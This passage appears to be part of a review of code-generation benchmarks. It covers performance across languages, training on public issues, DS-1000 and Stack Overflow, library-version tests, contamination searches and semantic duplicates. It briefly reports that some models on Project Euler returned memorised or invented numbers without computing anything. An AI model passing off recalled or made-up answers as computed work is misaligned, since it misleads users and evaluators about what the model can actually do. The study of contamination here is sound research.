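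### Common, rare and nearly unseen languages

Giving models the same problems in different programming languages can show how much exposure to a language in training matters. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, did this with HumanEval, MBPP and a set of 227 harder problems. They included Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages so new that the models could have seen very little of them. The table gives the results of four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on the harder problems.

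| Languages | Public GitHub repositories for each | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,000 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

Models do better in the middle row's languages than the repository counts would suggest. Racket has about a thousandth as many repositories as Python, but models still solved a good share of the problems in it. Skills seem to carry over between languages. In *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025), extra training on Java and Python improved a model's results in Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript.

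In Gleam and MoonBit, most failures were syntax errors, so the programs often did not run. Giagnorio and colleagues then trained an open model further on the little material they could find, 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. It then solved 12% of the harder problems in Gleam and 26% in MoonBit. This is good evidence that a lack of training data had been the main obstacle, because the problems and languages had not changed.

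Sharma and Chopra (a different Chopra) report an even larger gap with stronger models in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026). They set 80 problems in five languages that programmers invented mostly as jokes. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11% in the joke languages, even when it had the documentation and could correct its program up to five times after seeing the errors. However, the inventors made these languages hard on purpose, and Sharma and Chopra report no scores for human programmers. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, a problem that testing in Gleam largely avoids.

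The gap narrows a great deal when agents can test their own work. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents could see and run all the tests. Their success rates hardly depended on the language, except that Gemma, a small open model, did much worse in OCaml. A benchmark that reports only the share of problems solved would not show the other differences. For the same problem, agents produced 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python. Gemma spent much of its effort on OCaml's grammar, and in one analysis 92% of its failed versions did not compile. Some agents solved the problem in Python first and then translated the program.

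In large projects, the amount of public code in a language is no longer a useful guide to how well agents perform in it. *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on long development proposals for big software systems. The best agent did best in Python, as is usual, resolving 32% of the tasks, compared with at most 14% in Java, Go, Rust and C or C++, and none in TypeScript. But the average share of FAIL_TO_PASS tests that agents got to pass was 46% in Rust, 32% in Python and only 6% in Java, although Java has far more public code than Rust. One possible reason is that Rust's compiler catches many mistakes and explains them in detail. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) gives this as a reason that Rust suits agents.

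In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents write 58 complete programs from descriptions. One of Claude Code's 13 Python programs passed every test, compared with four of 11 in each of Java and JavaScript. All but one of its Python programs built successfully, the highest rate of any language. Python checks little before a program runs, so mistakes that a Java compiler would catch probably showed up only in the tests. Both of these benchmarks show that a Python score can't be converted into a score for another language by adjusting for how common that language is. Because the projects differ between languages and the numbers are small, the results don't establish that any language is harder for models than another.

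Models' reliance on familiar patterns is arguably not much of a problem for a team that writes ordinary Python with popular libraries. Most programming consists of such patterns, and a programmer who uses a well-known library writes code that colleagues can read and relies on code that thousands of other people have already tested. Twist and colleagues count this among the benefits of models' habits. For such a team, a Python benchmark is a fair sample of part of its work, even if the model learned the patterns through heavy repetition. The benchmark is less informative for a company with its own language or a large stock of old private code. Giagnorio and colleagues studied models that were good at Python and almost useless in Gleam, a weakness that a buyer could not have predicted from the Python scores. A small test on the company's own code would reveal that kind of weakness.

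### Practice on public issues

Models also learn to program through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run tests and give the reward without a human judge. An issue from a public code repository, together with the tests that came with its fix, is a ready-made task.

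SWE-Gym, released at the end of 2024, was an early open collection of such exercises. It has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, each with the software installed and the tests ready to run. SWE-Gym trained weaker models to imitate stronger models' successful attempts at the tasks, but the same environments can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Setting up these environments is laborious because an old version of a project may need old versions of everything it depends on. SWE-smith, from 2025, avoids most of this work by starting with a project whose tests pass and adding bugs until some of them fail. A model then writes an issue describing the bug. This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. Other efforts have automated the collection of real issues, including SWE-rebench, which gathered more than 21,000.

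An exercise of this kind has the same form as a SWE-bench task. Chopra reports that the builders of such training sets keep SWE-bench's own tasks out by excluding its 12 projects or by using only older material. That guards against repeated tasks, but the model still practises the format thousands of times. It learns to search for the fault, write a short script that reproduces it, change a few lines and run the tests, which gives it an advantage on SWE-bench even when every task is new to it.

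Much of what the model learns this way is useful, because programmers do fix bugs like this. But every exercise has a real fault and tests that can detect the fix. Actual bug reports are sometimes mistaken, and the right response may be to ask a question or leave the code alone. If the tests alone decide the reward, training also doesn't favour a clear change over a messy one that passes. The leading models' developers don't publish which exercises they use, so it is unknown how much of the rise in their models' scores comes from practising the format. LoLBench's long proposals have a different form, and most agents did badly on them even in Python, but those tasks are also much larger, so the low scores don't show how much the format matters.

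## What do tests built from Stack Overflow questions measure?

Stack Overflow pairs programming problems with solutions, while most public code shows only the finished program. Someone describes what they want, often with the code they tried and the error it gave, and other people reply with working code and an explanation. People now type much the same requests into coding assistants, so the site is good practice material for a model.

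The company behind Stack Overflow says that the site's content helps to train and improve models, in a statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The claim is plausible, although the company has an interest in making it because it sells licences to that content.

Stack Overflow answers vary in quality. Readers vote them up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Upvotes and acceptance show that an answer helped somebody, but it may still be wrong. For example, one person wanted to find table columns whose names contained "spike" but were not exactly "spike", and the answer with the most votes ignored the second condition. An answer can also stop working when a library changes but stay at the top of the page, and the warning that it no longer works may be in a comment further down. Votes are an even poorer guide to security, because insecure code often does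 what the asker wanted.

### How DS-1000 turned questions into tasks

The spike question is one of the sources for *DS-1000*. To build it, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) collected questions about seven Python data science libraries, including NumPy, pandas and the charting library Matplotlib. They kept questions with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer, drew 4,500 at random, and scored these for usefulness, clarity and whether a program could check the answer. They ended up with 451 questions. More than half of the original questions dropped out because they asked for explanations or other general help, so DS-1000 leaves out much of what people use Stack Overflow for.

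A forum post can't be run as it stands, so the team wrote code that sets up the data described in each question and shows the model what to name its result for the tests to find it. They made vague requests specific and replaced pictures of charts with written descriptions. They based the reference solutions on highly rated replies and corrected the errors they noticed, including the one about "spike". They also specified one version of each library, since the same line of code can work in one version and fail in another. The work took five people about 1,200 hours.

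Each task has only 1.6 test cases on average, but some of the tests are elaborate. If a task requires random numbers from a certain distribution, two correct programs will produce different numbers, so the scoring program runs a statistical test to check whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution. About a fifth of the tasks also restrict the code itself. A task may forbid loops, for example, because the person who posted the question wanted a faster built-in operation.

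To check the scoring, Lai and colleagues read 40 Codex programs for each of 70 problems. Only 1.8% of the programs that passed were wrong, and 5.7% of the problems (four of the 70) had at least one wrong program that passed. They compare the 5.7% with the 60% that Li and colleagues found for APPS. This overstates DS-1000's advantage, because the 60% was a share of the problems the model had apparently solved, while the 5.7% is a share of all problems. But even if Codex had solved only a third of the 70, the rate would be about 17%, so the DS-1000 tests seem much more reliable than those of APPS.

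### Altering the questions

Popular questions with public answers are a source of contamination. Lai and colleagues first tested for it on numpy-100, a set of exercises that GitHub users have copied more than 4,700 times. On 20 of these exercises, 72.5% of Codex's attempts were correct. When the team reworded the exercises or changed the surrounding code, the score fell to 50.8%. It fell to 23.6% when they changed what the exercise asked for without making it harder, for instance by asking for the position of the 99th element in a 6 × 7 × 8 block of numbers instead of the 100th. In 36% of cases, Codex still gave the answer to the original exercise, which is hard to explain unless it had memorised that answer.

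The team therefore also altered many of the Stack Overflow questions. The 1,000 tasks consist of the 451 originals and 549 altered versions. The table shows how Codex did on questions before and after each kind of change.

| Change | Example | Altered tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface: the same solution still works | Reword the request or replace the example data | 152 | 53.2% | 49.8% |
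| Semantic: a different solution of similar difficulty | Ask for the exponential of each column instead of its inverse | 235 | 47.2% | 38.2% |
| Difficult rewrite: a harder problem | Ask for the lowest values instead of the highest, in a different layout | 162 | 46.8% | 21.0% |

The last row is weak evidence about memory, because the new problems were made harder on purpose. The semantic changes, which are the most informative, lowered Codex's score by 9 points, compared with 49 on numpy-100. Lai and colleagues suggest that the Stack Overflow answers had been copied less often. Some of the 9-point drop may have nothing to do with remembered answers, because an altered request can be rarer than the original, and models generally do worse on rare requests. The researchers also relied on their own judgement that the difficulty had stayed the same.

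Despite this defence against memorisation, a model can pass the 451 original tasks by recalling their answers. Lai and colleagues published the altered tasks with their solutions in 2022, so later models may have trained on those too. The changes also don't rule out help from semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem in different words.

### Scores since 2022

The best model in the original paper, a version of Codex, solved 43.3% of DS-1000. GPT-4o has the highest score on the project's results page, Eval Arena's *DS1000*, at 59.9%. The page has no models newer than 2024, so it doesn't show what current models would score.

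Some of the lower scores on that page probably reflect the format of the test. The 70-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama scored 39.8%, but the version with extra training to follow instructions scored only 8.7%. The extra training is unlikely to have removed most of the model's knowledge of pandas. DS-1000 requires a model to fill a gap in existing code, and a model trained for conversation may add explanations or repeat code that is already there. DS-1000 also uses fixed library versions, which could lower the scores of newer models. Its version of pandas is 1.3.5, so code that is correct for a later version may fail.

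*DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores on a different set of Stack Overflow questions. The researchers found 17,257 posts from 2021 to 2025 in which someone wanted data-science code to run faster. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered the posts and turned those that remained into tasks. Two of the researchers then reviewed tasks until they had 1,000 good ones, and they also wrote the reference solutions. Only 17.5% of these solutions simply follow the accepted answer, and about half take a fundamentally different approach, so an accepted answer is often not the best one available.

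GPT-5.4 solved 66.9% of the tasks in one attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61.3%. A program failed if it gave a wrong output or took more than five seconds on any test. Gong and colleagues then compared the speed of the correct programs. The fastest correct program for a task scores 1, the slowest scores 0, and one that takes time t scores

(log t_slowest − log t) / (log t_slowest − log t_fastest)

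The score is logarithmic, so if the slowest program takes 10 seconds and the fastest takes 0.1, a program that takes 1 second scores 0.5. The logarithm matters because running times vary widely. On the median task, the slowest correct program took 14.5 times as long as the fastest.

The human reference solutions averaged 0.87 on this scale. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest speed score of any model, 0.74, but solved only 40.2% of the tasks. Each model's average covers only the tasks it solved, so Kimi-K2.5 may have had an easier set. The comparison with the human solutions has the same weakness, but it suggests that models often write working code that is slower than it needs to be. DS-1000 catches a little of this slow code by banning loops in some tasks, but most benchmarks penalize slow code only when a program runs out of time.

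### Reading a request from a stranger

Tests built from Stack Overflow questions mainly measure knowledge of libraries. The reference solutions in DS-1000 average 3.6 lines, and the difficulty is usually in knowing which function to use and how to call it. Contest problems require very few library functions and much more invention.

The tests also measure how well a model interprets a messy request. In one DS-1000 task, the asker wants to remove zeros and adjacent repeats from a list, so that [0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3] becomes [1, 2, 1, 3]. The asker explains that NumPy's "unique" function won't work because it removes all repeats and keeps the zero. Codex's solution used "unique" anyway, apparently because the model matched the question's topic to a common function and did not account for the rest of the question.

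*DSCodeBench* (2025), a rival benchmark built from code on GitHub, criticises DS-1000's prompts as long, conversational and vague. This is a fair criticism of a test whose answers must be marked right or wrong, but it is weaker as a criticism of the test's realism, since people do write like that to coding assistants. However, an assistant in normal use can ask what the person meant, as Stack Overflow users do in the comments, while a model taking DS-1000 cannot. DS-1000's prompts had also already been edited to remove the worst ambiguities.

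Stack Overflow questions are a poor source of tasks about large codebases, because askers cut their problem down until a stranger can understand it. Deciding which lines of code matter is a large part of debugging, and the asker has done it before the model sees the question. The tests also don't cover design or maintenance, because the model never has to deal with the consequences of its earlier design choices or change code that other parts of a program depend on.

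### Fewer than a thousand questions a month

Stack Overflow now receives far fewer new questions than it once did. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports fewer than 1,000 a month, based on the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
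| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and older months have had more time for deletions, so the real fall is probably steeper. AI can't be the only cause, because the monthly count had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame the site's harsh tone towards beginners and its moderators, who were quick to close questions as duplicates. But the count took more than eight years to almost halve, then fell by 99% in the less than four years since November 2022. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) summarises the company's own surveys, in which the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

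The people who write the answers are leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an increasing rate. The company replies that developers now ask harder questions and come to the site to check what an AI has told them. That may be true of the very small number of questions still asked, 969.

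With so few new questions, it is hard to build a fresh test from those newer than a model's knowledge cutoff. At September's rate, Stack Overflow would receive fewer than 12,000 questions a year on all subjects, while Gong and colleagues needed 17,257 posts about slow data-science code to get 1,000 tasks. Researchers still use the old material. For example, *ORCA* (2026), a test of translating data-science code, lists Stack Overflow among its sources.

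Models will also have fewer public questions and answers to learn from, because when a programmer solves a problem with an assistant, the exchange stays in a private conversation. A library released in 2026 will never get the thousands of public questions that pandas has. Model developers may be able to train on their own users' conversations, but open projects can't. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether documentation and code alone can make up for the loss.

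### Libraries that change

The best available evidence on this comes from tests of library versions. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 tasks about changes to 26 Python libraries that broke existing code. Each task specifies the version to use, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed. One task is to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with the option "bw", which Seaborn had replaced with two others, and its program failed.

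The strongest models of the time, such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved about half the tasks. They did worst on features newly added in a version, with success rates between 25% and 50%. The next table shows how three models did with help. In the third column, they had relevant pages of documentation, and in the fourth, they could correct a failed program after seeing the error from a sample test.

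| Model | No help | With documentation | After seeing the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

Running the code helped more than reading about it, perhaps because an error message points to the line that is out of date. The sample test also reveals part of what the hidden tests check, so the scores in the last column are somewhat inflated.

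GitChameleon measures a different skill from contest problems. Models' rankings on it had a correlation of only 0.21 with their rankings on LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems, and 0.55 with their rankings on SWE-bench, though both figures come from a small number of models.

Misra and colleagues chose only library versions from 2014 to 2023, so that most of the models' training data would include them. The failures therefore came largely from mixing up versions, and the test doesn't measure how well models use a library that wasn't in their training data. The models' results in the new languages Gleam and MoonBit suggest that they would use such a library badly from memory alone.

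Polars, the newer competitor of pandas, is a more hopeful case. In Gong and colleagues' test, an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 14.5% of the Polars tasks and 31.5% of the pandas tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 72.6% and 65.3%. This shows that a model can become good at a library that grew while Stack Overflow was shrinking. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 is better at Polars than at pandas, because the two sets of tasks differ. Polars still had several years of public questions, while a library released today will have almost none.

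## How much do scores on short problems owe to similar problems in the training data?

Contest problems and interview exercises don't go out of date the way questions about software libraries do, so solutions posted years ago are still useful to a model that trains on them. How much these solutions inflate a benchmark score depends on how many test problems have a copy in the training data and how much a copy helps the model.

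### Looking for the same text

Model developers mostly search training data for word sequences that also appear in the test tasks. A program lists every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in the tasks and removes training texts that contain any of them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers had disclosed about nine model releases. Every method they specified looks for shared runs of 10 to 20 words or tokens. Google also mentions a check on meaning for Gemini 2.5 but does not explain it.

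This kind of search misses reworded problems. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of "Given a list of integers, return the maximum element" and "Write a function that finds the largest number in an array". The two sentences describe the same task but have no two consecutive words in common.

Near-duplicate hashing tolerates small edits. BigCode's filter uses it to remove files that share most of their five-token runs. The filter turns each run into a number by a fixed scrambling rule, keeps only the smallest number for each file, and repeats this with many different rules. The chance that two files have the same smallest number equals the fraction of runs they share, so the filter can estimate that fraction without comparing the files in full. But a test task is often a single function, while a training file may hold dozens. In that case, the filter misses even an exact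 copy of the function, because the copy is only a small part of the file.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, avoided this problem by sliding a window the length of each reference solution along the training files, one character at a time. At each position they counted the edits needed to turn one text into the other. They then ran the 500 closest matches through Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' programs, which compares the structure of code and ignores variable names. They gave each match the higher of the two similarity scores. By counting edits, they found an MBPP solution that someone had turned into comments, which Dolos had scored at zero because comments aren't part of a program's structure. With Dolos, they found a test for repeated numbers inside a function about graphs that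 used different names.

Researchers searched the code in two open corpora, the Pile and part of The Stack. The Stack contained a perfect match for 20.8% of the MBPP solutions and 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions, although its makers had already run a text filter to remove both benchmarks. StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 41.6% of all MBPP problems but 33.8% of those without a match, so it solved about 71% of the matched ones.

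Matched problems could be easier, since short, common functions appear in a lot of code. Riddell and colleagues checked this with models trained on the Pile, which contained only 3.6% of the MBPP solutions. These models generally did worse on the problems matched in StarCoderBase's training data than on the rest, so easiness doesn't explain StarCoderBase's advantage on them. The check doesn't work for HumanEval, because the Pile and StarCoderBase's training data contained many of the same HumanEval solutions.

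### Looking for the same problem

Comparing programs also misses solutions that do the same job in a different way, so newer searches compare task descriptions instead. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A computer can compare these lists quickly, even for millions of texts.

Tasks with similar embeddings often share only a topic. Di and colleagues labelled 540 pairs of test and training tasks that had passed an embedding screen, and 51% were unrelated. Their tool, TRACER, therefore has a language model read each candidate pair and decide whether the tasks are the same, differ in a detail (such as also returning the position of the largest number), share only their main idea, or are unrelated. TRACER leaves out trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because they are so common in textbooks that we learn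 little from finding them in a corpus.

With GPT-5 as the judge, TRACER scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of duplicates it found with the share of its reported duplicates that were real. Three older methods, including one adapted from Riddell and colleagues, scored roughly 0.3 to 0.65. However, all 540 pairs had already passed the embedding screen, so the 0.92 doesn't reflect duplicates that the screen missed.

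### Testing the model when the data are secret

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can use membership inference, which tests whether a text is unusually predictable to the model. The simplest version uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts each successive piece of the text. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, report that an earlier perplexity detector for coding benchmarks was right only 40–50% of the time, no better than chance. Perplexity can mislead because an ordinary loop is predictable even if the model hasn't trained on it, while a complex program may remain hard to predict even if it has.

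Zhao and colleagues' method trains a stand-in model on half of a set of benchmark problems. A second program learns to recognise those problems from signs in the stand-in's answers, such as a high pass rate or code close to the reference solution, then checks the suspect model's answers for the same signs. It identified over 65% of the 108 APPS problems that earlier researchers had found in StarCoder's training data. StarCoder's success rate on those 108 was 4.9 times its rate on the other problems. Membership inference tests whether a model trained on one particular text, so it is likely to miss a model that learned the same problem from a reworded version.

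Another approach is to make small changes to the prompt that a person would ignore. In theory, a model that has memorised the answer fails abruptly as the changes increase, while one that has learned the general pattern gets worse gradually. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open models and measured the largest drop between one level of change and the next. StarCoder had drops of up to 0.8 on APPS, while a Qwen coding model's drops stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a large drop may also occur because a model can barely solve the problem in the first place. A small drop doesn't show that the training data contained no similar problems, because a model that has trained on twenty versions of a problem may cope well with a twenty-first.

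The clearest evidence of recall comes from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that each have a single number as the answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) had three inexpensive models write programs for 992 of the puzzles. Some of the programs returned a number without calculating anything. For puzzles 1 to 100, which people have discussed widely online, that number matched the published answer 44.3% of the time, because the models had memorized many of the answers. From puzzle 401 onward, the models made up the numbers, and only 0.1% matched.

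### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues carried out the largest search so far for reworded problems. They used Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if a model could learn enough from it to solve the test problem. The example may state the same task in other words, state a more general task, or supply the main idea of the solution.

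The team took 1% of the text from Olmo 3's initial training and all the data from its later training, about 260 GB in total. An embedding model found the closest matches to each test problem, and Gemini 3 Flash classified whether they were semantic duplicates. A stronger Gemini model then checked the pairs labeled as duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the 468 Codeforces problems. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one.

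In 63.2% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but could be solved with the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string, and its duplicate is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but someone who knew only the second would still have to notice that.

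Other pairs are close paraphrases, but the version in the training data doesn't always come with a correct solution. In one Codeforces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Bob tries to limit how many Alice gets. The training data contain nearly the same problem, but with a program that has Bob choose the moves that are best for Alice, so a model that learned this answer would get the problem wrong.

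The team regards its figures as minimums because it searched only a sample of the data and its judge missed some real duplicates. But a test problem counted as duplicated if the judges accepted any one of hundreds of candidates, so wrongly accepting even a few per hundred could raise the total. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of some kinds of non-duplicate, though the second check removed some of these mistakes. The MBPP figure is fairly reliable because so many of the closest matches were real duplicates, but the Codeforces figure is less certain.

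Spiesberger and colleagues then ran standard filters on the confirmed pairs to see what share each would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Near-duplicate hashing with a 13-word check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
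| All the tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which probably removed many of the easiest duplicates before this test began. The filters would do better on raw data. But the results show that a developer can follow normal practice and still leave thousands of reworded test problems in a corpus.

Closed corpora may contain more problems similar to those in the tests, because rewriting training text with a model creates new versions of the problems in it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, lists such synthetic data among the ways that test problems leak into training.

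### Training on exact and rewritten copies

To measure how much a duplicate helps, Spiesberger and colleagues split MBPP in half and gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 extra training on copies of one half, about 210 tasks. The copies were exact in one run, and in another Claude Opus 4.5 had reworded the tasks and written different Python solutions. The team then tested the model on the original tasks from both halves, and on HumanEval to see whether any gain carried over to another benchmark.

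| Extra training | MBPP tasks with copies in training (seen) | Other MBPP tasks (unseen) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that were not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen tasks but only 2.4 points on the unseen ones, as one would expect if the model had mainly memorised answers. Rewritten copies raised it by similar amounts on both, 8.7 points on the seen tasks and 7.2 on the unseen ones. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 2.4-point rise could easily be chance, and the 7.2-point rise is also uncertain.

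Spiesberger and colleagues mainly conclude that training on duplicates produces shallow generalisation, where scores improve on other tasks in the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Their coding result doesn't fit this. After training on rewritten MBPP tasks, Olmo 3 gained 11.7 points on HumanEval, more than on the MBPP tasks it had practised. It seems to have got better at writing short Python functions in general. One possible reason is that Claude, a much stronger model, wrote the new solutions and put an explanatory comment above each line. Olmo 3 may have learned from the quality of these examples as well as from the tasks.

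The evidence for shallow generalisation comes mainly from story and logic puzzles. Training on either exact or rewritten copies of murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark raised the score from 66% to between 86% and 88%, on both seen and unseen mysteries. Scores on a second set of detective stories stayed at about 28%, but random guessing would score 24%, so that set may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. On the logic puzzles, exact copies helped but rewritten ones mostly didn't. The comparison test for these puzzles consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Olmo 3's earlier training had also mistakenly included exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles.

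In another experiment, the team tried to match the amount of duplication in real data, estimating from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test task. It trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples, and on the same set with 500 of the examples replaced by rewritten mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. The models trained on the rewritten mysteries ended up scoring 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries. The experiment doesn't measure how much duplicates raise coding scores, because the estimated rate came from code but the test was on mysteries, and one training example in 20 was a mystery.

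The team searched for duplicates of Codeforces problems but did not train a model on them. The 75.9% therefore measures how common similar problems are in the data, but not how much they raise scores on a contest benchmark. Similar problems might also affect larger models differently, because these models need less help with simple exercises but retain more of their training data. Meeus and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 reproduced the logic of functions in its training data at rates 20–70% higher than the 7-billion-parameter version.

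### Rewriting contest problems

Researchers can test stronger models without access to their training data by rewriting known problems and seeing whether scores fall. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Retrieval* with 342 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They changed the names, story and examples but kept the algorithm, and confirmed that programs that solved the original problem still solved the new version.

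Gemini 3 Flash did worse on the rewritten problems, both those from September 2024 to January 2025 and those from the following three months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse only on the older set. Its score on the newer set hardly changed, so the rewriting probably didn't make the problems much harder, and recognition of the original text is a good explanation for the lower scores. The result also suggests that contamination affects models differently, so subtracting the same number of points from every score would not correct for it.

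*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger falls, but its method wasn't designed to measure recall alone. The study used pairs of textbook problems that differ in one detail. For example, a program may have to colour the points of a network with either two or three colours so that linked points never match. A fast method exists for two colours, but nobody knows a fast one that always works for three. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem for up to ten rounds, trying to make four other models fail, while automatic checks made sure that the correct answer stayed the same.

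Scores fell by 29.6 points on problems that have a fast method and by 19.5 on the others. Some fall was almost guaranteed, because the rewriting continued until models failed. The new versions were also long, averaging 378 words, and some were written to make a hard problem look easy or an easy one look hard. A person who had never seen the originals might well have found the new versions harder too. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, still solved 94.4% of the disguised problems with a fast method, so it didn't need the textbook wording to find the right algorithm.

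*The Imitation Game* (2026) turned Codeforces problems into stories that models were meant to reason through without writing code. The stories slightly lowered performance on easy problems but raised it substantially on the hardest ones. The paper's explanation is that models given a hard problem in its usual form tended to try to recall the source or reconstruct the code, which was the wrong strategy.

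All these tests change the problem's text but keep the algorithm. A lower score is therefore evidence that the model relied on familiar wording, but a steady score doesn't rule out that the model was trained on many problems that use the same algorithm.

### Practice and recall

One reply is that students also learn from similar problems, and it is not considered cheating for a contestant to practise on many of them before a contest. Developers deliberately train models the same way. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes training on a large collection of contest problems, including synthetic material, and then testing on the 2025 and 2026 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a model may be useful even if it works only on tasks like those in its training data, as long as that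 data covers most of the tasks people need.

This reply is good when the test resembles the work. It is weaker when someone treats a contest score as a sign that a model can find new ideas, because a problem no longer requires a new idea if the training data contains a semantic duplicate of it.

Having seen a problem doesn't guarantee success either. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on problems published before both models' knowledge cutoffs, and the models still did badly on some hard types. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had agents rebuild software from a description and measured how many 12-token runs in the new code also appeared in the public original. Code with substantial overlap did not always work, so models can remember pieces of a solution without being able to put them together.

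To separate practice from recall, researchers can change a problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as Lai and colleagues did with their NumPy exercises, or ask for something that the public solutions don't contain. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) required a formal specification and a machine-checked proof along with the program. GPT-5.5 solved 97.51% of its public contest problems when only the program was required, but only 6.76% when all three parts were. This gap doesn't measure memorisation, because writing such proofs is a separate and difficult skill that many good programmers lack.

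The most direct evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the semantic duplicates, then testing both on the original problems, unseen problems from the same source, and a different benchmark that isn't too hard for either. If the duplicates raised scores only on the original problems, the model would mostly be recalling answers, whereas a gain on all three tests would show that it had learned a skill. Spiesberger and colleagues' MBPP experiment comes close to this, although Olmo 3 had already been trained on duplicates of every MBPP task before the experiment began. Doing the same for contest problems with a frontier model would require its developer's cooperation. Outsiders can instead use problems written after the model's knowledge cutoff, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that a recent publication date alone doesn't prove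 that a test is uncontaminated.

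## What does winning new programming contests show?

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the programmer Horace He pointed out that it solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none out of ten recent ones. AI Snake Oil's newsletter article *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reported that GPT-4, whose knowledge cutoff was September 2021, regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September of that year but none published after 12 September. Problems published a week apart in the same category should be about equally hard, so GPT-4 had probably memorised at least part of the older solutions.

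A model can't have memorised problems published after its training cutoff. Programming contests supply new problems every week, along with hidden tests and the results of thousands of human contestants.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

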